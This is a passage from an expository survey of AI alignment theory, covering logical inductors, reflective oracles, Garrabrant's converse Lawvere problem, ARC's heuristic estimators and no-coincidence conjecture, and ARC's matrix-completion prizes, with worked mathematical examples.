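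Many of the requirements follow from this. If the market kept pricing φ at 50 cents and "not φ" at 40 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure to receive $1. If it kept charging 30 cents for a bet that a distant digit of π is 7, a trader could profit by selling those bets. Prices must also reflect some facts before anyone proves them. Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem a day, but the proofs take far longer to find. The price of each theorem on the day it appears must still approach $1 as the days go on, or a trader could keep profiting by buying the theorems too cheaply.

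To show that logical inductors exist, the paper constructs one in three steps:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and give each one a budget by cancelling any trade that could cost more than it has left.
2. Combine them into a single firm that copies each trader on a small enough scale for the total risk to stay limited. If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. Each day, find prices at which the firm can't expect to gain whatever turns out to be true.

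The third step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. This theorem states that any continuous map from a solid ball, or any shape that can be deformed into one, to itself leaves some point where it is. Start with any prices p, and let F(p) be the number of shares in each statement that the firm would buy at those prices, with sales counted as negative. Now replace each price pᵩ with

max(0, min(1, pᵩ + F(p)ᵩ)).

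This adjustment raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. By Brouwer's theorem, it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. A computer can find prices close enough to these to keep the firm's total gains over all days finite.

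### What logical induction left unsolved

The construction is far too slow to use. To enforce the budgets, it checks every combination of truth values for the traded statements, and k unrelated statements have 2^k combinations. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, so the prices could be absurd for the first trillion days.

No logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If a fast program could compute the prices, a trader could run it to find out whether a statement such as "the price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents" was true. The trader would buy the statement for less than 50 cents if it was true, or sell it for at least 50 cents if it was false, and gain at least 50 cents either way. By repeating this on other days, it would exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore has to be slower than all the traders it defeats.

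The paper also left open the agenda's problem about decisions. An agent that is nearly sure what it will do still needs to know what would happen if it did something else, and the market gives traders no incentive to estimate those outcomes sensibly. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea to choices by having competing hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. The Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimators have a related aim, since they also revise an estimate before anyone has a proof.

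### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Two agents that try to predict each other face a regress, because each prediction depends on the other. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play a game repeatedly and learn about one another by updating probabilities. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if the players' initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability to the others' actual strategies.

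The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which of those strategies the other players will use. This is hard because, if the players consider every computable strategy, the best response is generally not computable, so each player uses a strategy that the others have ruled out.

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may use randomness and consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

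This freedom removes the usual paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the true probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem implies that there is an oracle that is consistent for all programs at once.

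In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a program can compute using one such oracle, including the best responses. They also proved that players eventually come within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown environment, if they occasionally pick a hypothesis according to its probability and act on it for a while.

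The solution is exact but idealised. A program can approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have settled. All the players must also use the same oracle. Many games have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone on the right, and the shared oracle in effect picks one. The theorem does not cover how agents built by different companies would come to share an oracle. Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the result to a broader class of games in 2025.

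### Garrabrant's exact question

FairBot and the Löbian obstacle both depend on self-reference, while logical inductors and reflective oracles depend on Brouwer's theorem or related theorems. In March 2017, Garrabrant asked whether a single argument could cover both groups. Many people date the question to 2018 because the AI Alignment Forum republished it at its launch that November.

Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of all continuous functions from X to the numbers between 0 and 1. A topological space is a set of points with enough structure to determine which functions are continuous.

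The points of X stand for agents. Each agent observes another agent and cooperates with some probability, so its policy is a function from X to [0,1]. The map f takes an agent to its policy. Since f is continuous, a small change to an agent changes its policy only slightly. Since f is surjective onto [0,1]^X, each continuous policy is the policy of at least one agent.

If such a space exists, Brouwer's theorem for the interval follows from an argument that William Lawvere published in 1969. Take any continuous function g from [0,1] to itself. The rule that sends each x to g(f(x)(x)) is a continuous policy, so it belongs to some agent a. Applying the rule to a itself gives

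f(a)(a) = g(f(a)(a)),

so f(a)(a) is a point that g leaves where it is.

The same argument usually shows that a map of this kind is impossible. If policies could only be "yes" or "no", g could swap the two answers and would have no fixed point. Cantor used this swap to prove that no set can be matched one-to-one with its subsets. The contradiction does not arise for the interval, because every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point, but it does arise for a circle, because a rotation can move every point.

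In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) posed a stronger version of the problem, which requires a space X and a continuous map f from X to [0,1]^X such that every continuous map from X to [0,1]^X agrees with f at some point of X. Such a space would contain a perfect FairBot, an agent that cooperates with exactly the probability that its opponent cooperates with it. If the opponent's probability of cooperating were always one minus FairBot's, both would cooperate with probability 1/2.

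### Who answered what

The first results ruled out special cases. Sam Eisenstat showed that f cannot be a perfect matching that is continuous in both directions. Such an f would give a way to choose a fixed point of every function on the interval so that the choice changes continuously with the function. That is impossible because a function's only fixed point can jump from one end of the interval to the other as the function gradually changes. David Simmons ruled out a large class of well-behaved spaces in the comments under the problem, after readers had found errors in earlier versions of the proof. In January 2019 Armstrong ruled out all manifolds, such as surfaces, and countable unions of them. These include the number line with the whole numbers removed, which Armstrong had earlier hoped would be a solution.

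Eisenstat also considered a version in which computable functions replace continuous ones and programs may consult a reflective oracle. In this version, the answer to both of Garrabrant's questions is yes. An agent is a program, and its policy is the probability that it outputs 1 on each input. Some programs never produce an answer, but the oracle makes it possible to convert them into programs that do, without changing the ones that already worked. Deriving Brouwer's theorem from this argument is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem. Eisenstat thought this version was equally useful for studying agents.

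The mathematician Rupert McCallum at first announced a positive answer to the original question, but Alex Mennen pointed out that the argument used two different topologies on the same set of points. McCallum kept this construction in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (2020) as a generalised version of Lawvere's argument. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that this version needs extra conditions. McCallum also announced that the answer to the original question is no.

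The argument for that negative answer has a gap. It uses a restricted collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members, and it requires a continuous function on the interval, also computable from the collection, with no fixed point in the collection. Such functions exist on a square but not on an interval. If the function maps some fraction to itself, that fraction is a fixed point in the collection. If it moves every fraction, a computer can tell whether it moves each one up or down, and can then close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. Unless someone repairs this step, Garrabrant's original question is still open.

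Bauer and Hanson came close to a positive answer in *The Countable Reals* (2024). They constructed a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which some usual principles fail, including the rule that every statement is either true or false. In this universe, one list contains every real number, and another contains every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Such a sequence is a function from the whole numbers to [0,1], so the whole numbers can play the role of X, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. Nobody knows whether every function on the real numbers is continuous there. Eisenstat had suggested in 2017 that a topos might be the right setting, but Bauer and Hanson started from a 2004 construction by Joseph Miller and cite no work from MIRI.

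Few alignment researchers seem to have used any of these answers. The posts that link to *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, where Garrabrant posed the original question, are mostly attempts to solve it, reviews of AI safety charities, and MIRI's fundraising appeals. McCallum suggested an application to agents with limited computing power in *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, but Mennen showed that one of its main examples was vacuous. Garrabrant's question was the most exact of MIRI's problems, but later researchers made more use of logical induction and reflective oracles, which gave them definitions they could adapt.

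### Why MIRI moved on

MIRI began to divide its effort before it published logical induction. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" and announced that MIRI would spend about half its time on a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 MIRI began another programme, which involved more engineering, and kept the results private by default. Malo Bourgon reported for MIRI in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. Meanwhile, a small team had continued to work on the older problems. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant restated many of them as questions about "embedded agency", the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

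In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a system that people could not control. The agent foundations team left later that year.

This explanation is about timing; none of the main theorems had turned out to be false. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that the work would help whether advanced AI was ten years away or a hundred. But they also thought the theory had to be developed before the systems it was meant to make safe, and by 2024 MIRI no longer expected that to happen.

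Some former MIRI researchers have continued this work. Demski left in 2024, looked for independent funding, and kept working on tiling, now with probabilistic agents. Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much of the original problem matters. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's programme, agrees that the Löbian obstacle is important for an AI system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would rather begin with systems whose basic learning method stays fixed, because it might be easier to prove something useful about them.

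## The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture

A logical inductor gives weight to a kind of argument only after that kind has led to good predictions. ARC wants an algorithm that recognises a good argument immediately, even when the argument is not a proof. The project is based on the belief that surprising mathematical facts have explanations. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, published in 2025, states that belief precisely for one kind of computation.

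### Heuristic estimators

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that would take a quantity X and any number of arguments about it, and return a best guess at X. It would always give an answer, whereas a proof checker gives one only when it receives a valid proof. The estimator has to handle several arguments at once because, unlike a proof, an argument can be overturned by a later one.

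They asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For every proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator sees.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
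- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

Two of these are informal, because nobody has defined an irrelevant argument or a reason to think that two quantities are related.

Simple estimators fail even in simple cases. Suppose the arguments are proofs that X lies between two bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. But the estimator gives each product 1/2, so its four estimates add up to 2.

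Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracks chosen correlations within a calculation but sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They deliberately did not require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

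In 2024 the same three researchers and two colleagues proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, a requirement modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. If an estimator predicts that another argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. They found it hard to tell whether a given estimator meets this requirement, and they did not find one with all the properties they wanted.

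### A circuit with three inputs

ARC chose circuits as a simple setting for studying such estimates. A circuit is a fixed sequence of logical operations, called gates, on bits. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the input bits are random.

Take three input bits x, y and z, and compute

- a = x OR y,
- b = y OR z,
- s = x XOR z, which is 1 when x and z differ.

The output is (a AND s) XOR (s AND b).

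The simplest method treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. Then a and b are each 1 with probability 3/4, and s with probability 1/2. Each AND gate gives 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 1/4, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give a 1.

The first argument is that both AND gates use s, so the output equals s AND (a XOR b). Treating a, b and s as independent then gives an estimate of 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, or about 0.19. The second argument is that a and b both depend on y. If y is 1, a and b are both 1 and the output is 0. If y is 0, a XOR b equals s. The output is therefore 1 exactly when s is 1 and y is 0. These two events are independent, so the estimate becomes 1/4, which is correct.

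With only eight possible inputs, it would have been easier to try them all. For larger circuits, people usually rely on sampling. But distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) by sampling would take about 2^256 runs, while a heuristic argument could do it quickly for many circuits. Sampling also doesn't explain the answer. It would work equally well on a circuit scrambled to hide how it functions, whereas Christiano and colleagues want an estimate that comes from the circuit's structure. They could not exactly define the difference between sampling and this kind of estimate. Banning randomness would not be enough, since an algorithm could sample from a fixed list of inputs that merely looks random.

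Arguments can also conflict. Suppose the quantity is the total weight of the round trips that visit every point of a network once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One argument corrects a naive estimate using the links that leave each point, and another corrects it using the links that arrive at each point. If all the weights are positive, one can treat the two corrections as independent and multiply them. For example, if one correction doubles the naive estimate and the other triples it, the combined estimate is six times the naive one.

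The combined estimate was more accurate than either correction alone on many kinds of random network, but it did worse than the naive estimate on networks with a few very heavy links. Christiano and colleagues traced this failure to a correlation between the two corrections. Both involve drawing links at random in proportion to their weight, so drawing the same heavy link twice spoils both at once. Accounting for this correlation usually made the combined estimate better than either correction alone again.

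### Gowers's principle

The failure had a reason, and ARC believes that such failures always do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle, which states that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He proposed it to explain why people believe some unproved statements. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, but most mathematicians are confident that it does. If 11% of the digits were 3s, there ought to be a reason, and there is no sign of one.

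The reason need not be a proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. The count that should balance between the two remainders also includes the squares of odd primes, each with a weight of one half. These squares always leave remainder 1, so the primes alone must leave remainder 3 more often. The Alignment Research Center points out that people understand why the bias exists, although the proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

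Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how much a newly noticed reason can change a probability estimate. If cubes behaved like random numbers of the same density, the equation would have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three would have a and b at most a million. A search of that range finds none. Under the random model, this has a probability of about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. However, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

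Usually no such formula exists and the random model is right. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the same heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, though rare ones. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues tried to express the principle in terms of estimators. They call an estimator sound if, for every true statement, whenever some arguments push the estimated probability towards zero, further arguments can raise it again. An estimator that always outputs the conclusion of the longest argument is sound, so the property is interesting only for an otherwise reasonable estimator. Nobody had such an estimator, so ARC needed a formulation of the principle that did not depend on finding one first.

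### The conjecture

ARC formulated its conjecture in 2023. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one, so the output always determines the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, called the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a string of bits π, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time. It must satisfy two conditions:

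1. For every circuit C that has property P, some advice string makes V accept, and the length of this string is at most polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC suggests one way to draw a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers, and each layer randomly divides the 3n wires among n gates with three inputs and three outputs. Each gate computes a random one of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

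For n = 10, the circuit has 30 input bits. If the last ten are zeros, the other 20 are free, which leaves 2^20 inputs, or about a million. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 1/1,024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should therefore do so. The chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1024),

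or about 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is about e^(−2^n).

A circuit is much more likely to have property P through structure than by chance. If it consists only of NOT gates, one on each wire, any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. One bit is enough if it starts among the last ten input bits, passes through every layer with an odd number of flips in total, and ends up among the last ten output bits. A 0 in that position then always becomes a 1, so the circuit has property P. A random gate preserves a given bit, possibly flipped or moved to another wire, with probability 3/35. Over 100 layers, such a path exists in roughly one random circuit in 10^106, which is far more common than the 1 in 10^445 expected by chance. The advice could give the bit's path, and V could check each gate along it.

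Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, reports that ARC generated small random circuits with property P and that the structure responsible for the property was obvious in each. One would expect this from the calculation, but the result is weak evidence about large circuits, which might have property P for subtler reasons.

Some readers objected that many mathematical facts are true for no reason. For example, a particular program may happen to stop after exactly 100 steps. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the principle has to take into account how many such facts there are. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so about ten of them should have a property that occurs 1% of the time, and those ten need no explanation. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to occur among all the possibilities.

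The circuits meet this standard once n is large enough. At n = 10, ARC's method can produce about 10^6,400 circuits, so many of them should have property P by luck. At n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits, but each has only about a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having P by luck, so none would be expected to. The lucky circuits at small n don't undermine the conjecture, because a verifier can handle finitely many sizes by brute force.

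V must sometimes accept circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only the scrambled bits matter, and 2^n settings of them end in n zeros. Each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so on average one does. In about 37% of these circuits none does, so those circuits have property P. V cannot distinguish them from the rest, and it must accept every circuit with property P, so it has to accept the whole group because the first n bits are unchanged. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny fraction of all random circuits.

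### The versions that ARC discarded

ARC first tried networks instead of circuits. It called the number of triangles in a random network of suitable density an outrageous coincidence if the number was far above average, and asked whether a short piece of advice could always show a verifier why the number was so high. The verifier had to run in linear time, because a polynomial-time verifier could just count the triangles. The answer turned out to be yes, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to a related problem about matrices, and ARC concluded that these settings were too simple.

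ARC's first version of the conjecture for circuits used ordinary gates and a single output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version failed for two reasons.

Random circuits of this kind do not behave like random functions. Ordinary gates lose information. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. After enough layers, the differences between inputs can disappear. Under some of the most natural ways of choosing a deep circuit at random, most circuits give the same output on every input, so it is not surprising to find one that always outputs 1.

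The other was that the conjecture could have been resolved trivially by a verifier that needed no explanation. The verifier could run the circuit on 100 random-looking inputs and accept if every output was 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, while one that behaved like a random function would pass with probability 2^(−100).

In the second version, the circuit had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that it never output all zeros. This is still an outrageous coincidence, because a random function would output all zeros on about 2^n of its 2^(2n) inputs. But sampling is very unlikely to find one of those inputs, since they make up only one in 2^n of the total. For n = 100, it would take about 10^30 tries. This stopped the sampling trick, but the circuits still lost information. A circuit that gives the same output on every input, for example, will usually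 avoid all zeros, which is not surprising.

Reversible gates solve this second problem because they never merge two inputs. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random shuffles. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so it leaves three zeros unchanged. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore maps an input of all zeros to itself and can never have property P. With such circuits, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. Drawing from all 40,320 gates avoids this problem.

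ARC does not insist on the conjecture's current wording and will want to revise it if somebody finds a clever sampling method that satisfies the two conditions.

### Why the 99% clause matters

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is in coNP, since a single input that ends in zeros and gives an output that ends in zeros proves that the circuit lacks P.

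It is also one of the hardest problems in coNP, as a reduction shows. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) is 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, and every problem in coNP reduces to deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1.

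If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99% of random circuits, an advice string that V accepted would be a short proof of property P. Every problem in coNP would have short proofs for "yes" as well as for "no", so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a verifier exists. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, and so do ARC's researchers.

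The 99% clause makes the verifier's task much easier. Almost all random circuits look random in every simple respect, so V can accept any circuit that doesn't, such as one with an unusual mix of gates, without further checks. Only circuits that look typical need a stricter check.

Even so, neither a proof nor a refutation looks likely. If the conjecture is false, and circuits with property P are as rare as they seem, then NP does not equal coNP. It would follow that P does not equal NP, because P = NP implies NP = coNP. Any refutation that did not depend on an accident of the wording would therefore be at least as hard as solving the Clay Mathematics Institute's P versus NP problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

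An explicit counterexample also could not refute the conjecture. It would be a family of ever larger circuits for which the necessary advice grows too long. To show that these circuits refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that they all have property P, but V could then accept that proof as advice for every one of them. When a reader raised this point, Neyman answered that someone could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by proving that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

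To prove that a verifier works, someone would have to rule out that any large circuit has property P by luck. Such a circuit is extremely unlikely to exist, but ARC expects that it is impossible to turn this improbability into a proof, so it thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. For ARC's purposes, such a verifier could be more useful than a proof that one exists, because it would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments.

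### De Bona's amplification

The figure of 99% is arbitrary, and De Bona asked whether a verifier that achieves it could be turned into a better one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a weakened version, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack property P. Hilton considers this version equivalent to the original if circuits with property P are extremely rare. If they were more common, he would abandon the conjecture, because property P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

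Call a circuit a false positive if V accepts it with some advice although it lacks property P. The method has four steps:

1. A false positive has a short proof that it is one, consisting of the advice that V accepts and an input that violates property P. Recognising false positives is therefore a problem in NP.
2. Recognising circuits that lack property P is one of the hardest problems in NP. There is therefore a fast translation that turns each circuit C into another circuit f(C), such that C is a false positive exactly when f(C) lacks property P.
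3. If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) has property P too, and V accepts both circuits with suitable advice. A new verifier can therefore demand advice for both and still accept every circuit with property P.
4. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks property P. The new verifier accepts C only if V wrongly accepts f(C) as well.

Each repetition should remove more false positives, unless the translation sends every false positive to another false positive. De Bona therefore assumes that there is always a translation that lets the verifier catch at least a fixed fraction δ of them, and calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. If δ were 10%, 88 rounds would reduce the share of wrongly accepted circuits from 1% to less than one in a million. Each round makes the verifier slower, and the bound on its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed share of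 errors.

A stronger conclusion can be a reason to doubt the premise, and De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. Hilton found the amplified version plausible, given how slow the verifier may become, so a proof of the amplification without the extra assumption would not make him much less confident in the principle. He did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true. Another reply from ARC warned about a stronger assumption that De Bona had mentioned, under which the verifier would slow down far less. Since there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, every error could then be removed, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the reply said was unlikely to be easy to show.

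### Neural networks instead of circuits

ARC is interested in reversible circuits only as a model of neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. They needed random networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

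Each neuron in such a network adds up its inputs with random weights and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. Suppose that two inputs to the network produce values with correlation k in one layer. In a very wide network, with the weights scaled to keep the values at a constant size, the correlation in the next layer is

E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)²],

where u and v are standard normal random numbers with correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that if σ is nonlinear, this correlation settles at a fixed value as the layers go on, unless one input is a multiple of the other. The fixed value is zero exactly when σ has an average of zero on standard normal inputs.

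The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its average is about 0.40, so it fails the test. Two inputs that start with correlation 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after the next three layers, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network therefore produces nearly the same output for different inputs, much like the circuits that spoiled ARC's earlier versions. Subtracting the average from ReLU solves the problem. A correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 in the next two layers, and keeps falling towards zero. The function tanh already has an average of zero because it treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

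This result is weaker than the corresponding one for reversible circuits. William Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are independent except for an exponentially small error. For networks of practical width, Dunbar and Aaronson get only a polynomially small error, and they use an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width.

They also stated a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. In this version, a network has the rare property if none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The rest is the same as ARC's statement. They take no position on whether it is true.

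As worded, however, the property does not seem to be rare. Each output number is negative with probability 1/2, so a given input makes all n of them negative with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number that do this is exactly one. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. The conjecture would then be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. This is easy to fix by changing the property to require that no input makes even the first n/2 output numbers all negative. The expected number of inputs that do so would be 2^(n/2), and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

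### What ARC would do if the conjecture were false

A trained neural network's surprising property is that it predicts its training data far better than a random network does. ARC wants to explain this completely, in terms of the network's internal structure. It wants algorithms to use these explanations, which it does not expect people to be able to read. One use would be to estimate the probability of a very rare but disastrous output. Another would be mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a network produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. Winer lists this as an optional part of ARC's plan in 2026.

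ARC wrote that a refutation might lead it to give up this aim and turn to other research, unless the refutation resulted from a mistake in the conjecture's wording. Dunbar and Aaronson similarly conclude that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models.

A proof would tell ARC less than a disproof, because ARC considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. A verifier might work even if its advice describes no structure in the circuit. The conjecture also requires only that the advice exists, and finding it for a given circuit could still take impossibly long. Moving from random circuits to trained networks is a further assumption. Simply restating the conjecture in terms of good predictions would not work, because a verifier could test those by running the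 network on a sample of data. The same trick ruined ARC's first version for circuits. David Matolcsi has raised wider objections to ARC's plan for finding explanations.

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. Hilton and colleagues reported a counterexample that month, but to a different conjecture, about estimators that beat random sampling. ARC offered no prize for the no-coincidence conjecture. A prize would probably have gone unclaimed, because a refutation would have to settle P versus NP and a proof may not exist. ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while before publishing it, and its research has since centred on the matching sampling principle.

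## The Alignment Research Center's prizes for estimation algorithms

ARC has twice offered money for algorithms related to its heuristic estimators. In 2023 it offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two exact questions about matrices, and nobody fully answered them. In 2026 it launched a contest that ranks entries by a numerical score. ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but the best methods in the contest's first phase tended to be refined forms of sampling.

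### Filling in a matrix

Take three arrows of length 1. Suppose the dot product of the first and second is 0.8, and so is that of the second and third. The table of all their dot products has the rows

(1, 0.8, x), (0.8, 1, 0.8), (x, 0.8, 1),

where x is unknown. A dot product of 0.8 means an angle of about 37°, so the first and third arrows are at most 74° apart, and x lies between 0.28 and 1.

ARC's first question was how quickly a computer can tell whether the missing entries of a matrix can be filled in to make it positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if the sum of Mᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j is at least 0 for every list of real numbers v. This is true exactly when the entries of M are the dot products of some list of vectors. Sometimes the matrix can't be completed even though each known entry is possible on its own. For example, if four vectors have length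 1 and the dot products of vectors 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 are all 1, then the four vectors are identical, so the dot product of vectors 1 and 4 cannot be 0. For an n × n matrix with m known entries, including the diagonal, ARC wanted an algorithm that takes about nm steps.

The second question starts from a matrix A and asks for a filling instead of a yes or no. The known entries are m of the dot products between the rows of A. A filling exists, because the remaining dot products are one, but computing them all takes too long. ARC asked for a valid filling in about mn steps, which is the time needed to compute the m known entries at about n steps each. In the example with three arrows, x = 0.64 would be a valid answer, whatever the true value is.

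The questions came from ARC's work on estimators. For a table of dot products, the sum of Mᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ is the squared length of a combination of the arrows, so it can't be negative. An estimator that guessed x = 0 would break this rule, because for v = (1, −1, 1) it would estimate a squared length of 3 − 3.2 = −0.2. According to ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, this was close to one of the simplest cases in which ARC had found no reasonable fast estimator. ARC would also pay for a proof that either problem was hard, under any hardness assumption already in the literature.

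### Precision, payment and a later solution

ARC allowed small errors, so an algorithm could accept a matrix if the sum was never below −ε for any v of length 1. But as ε shrank, the running time could grow only polynomially in log(1/ε). Improving the precision from a thousandth to a millionth doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by a thousand.

Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos argued that this requirement was too strict. Algorithms that exploit a mostly empty matrix usually multiply it by a vector repeatedly, and the number of multiplications grows like a power of 1/ε. During the contest, ARC came to suspect that no algorithm could meet the original terms for the first question, and offered to pay for one that only had to distinguish matrices with no valid filling from those with a filling safely inside the limit. ARC had also reworded the question so that the diagonal was known, after readers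 found awkward special cases.

Nobody submitted a complete solution. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500. One went to Bagchi and Stavrianos for their analysis, one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, and one to Shalev Ben-David for a reduction to another known quantity.

In January 2024, after the contest had closed, Angell (2024) answered both questions in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, with running times that grow like powers of 1/ε. For the first question, the algorithm looks for a certificate that no filling exists, in the form of a positive semidefinite matrix with zeros wherever the given matrix has gaps. Multiplying two positive semidefinite matrices entry by entry and adding up the results never gives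 a negative total. Because of the zeros, the total here is the same however the gaps are filled, so a negative total proves that no filling exists.

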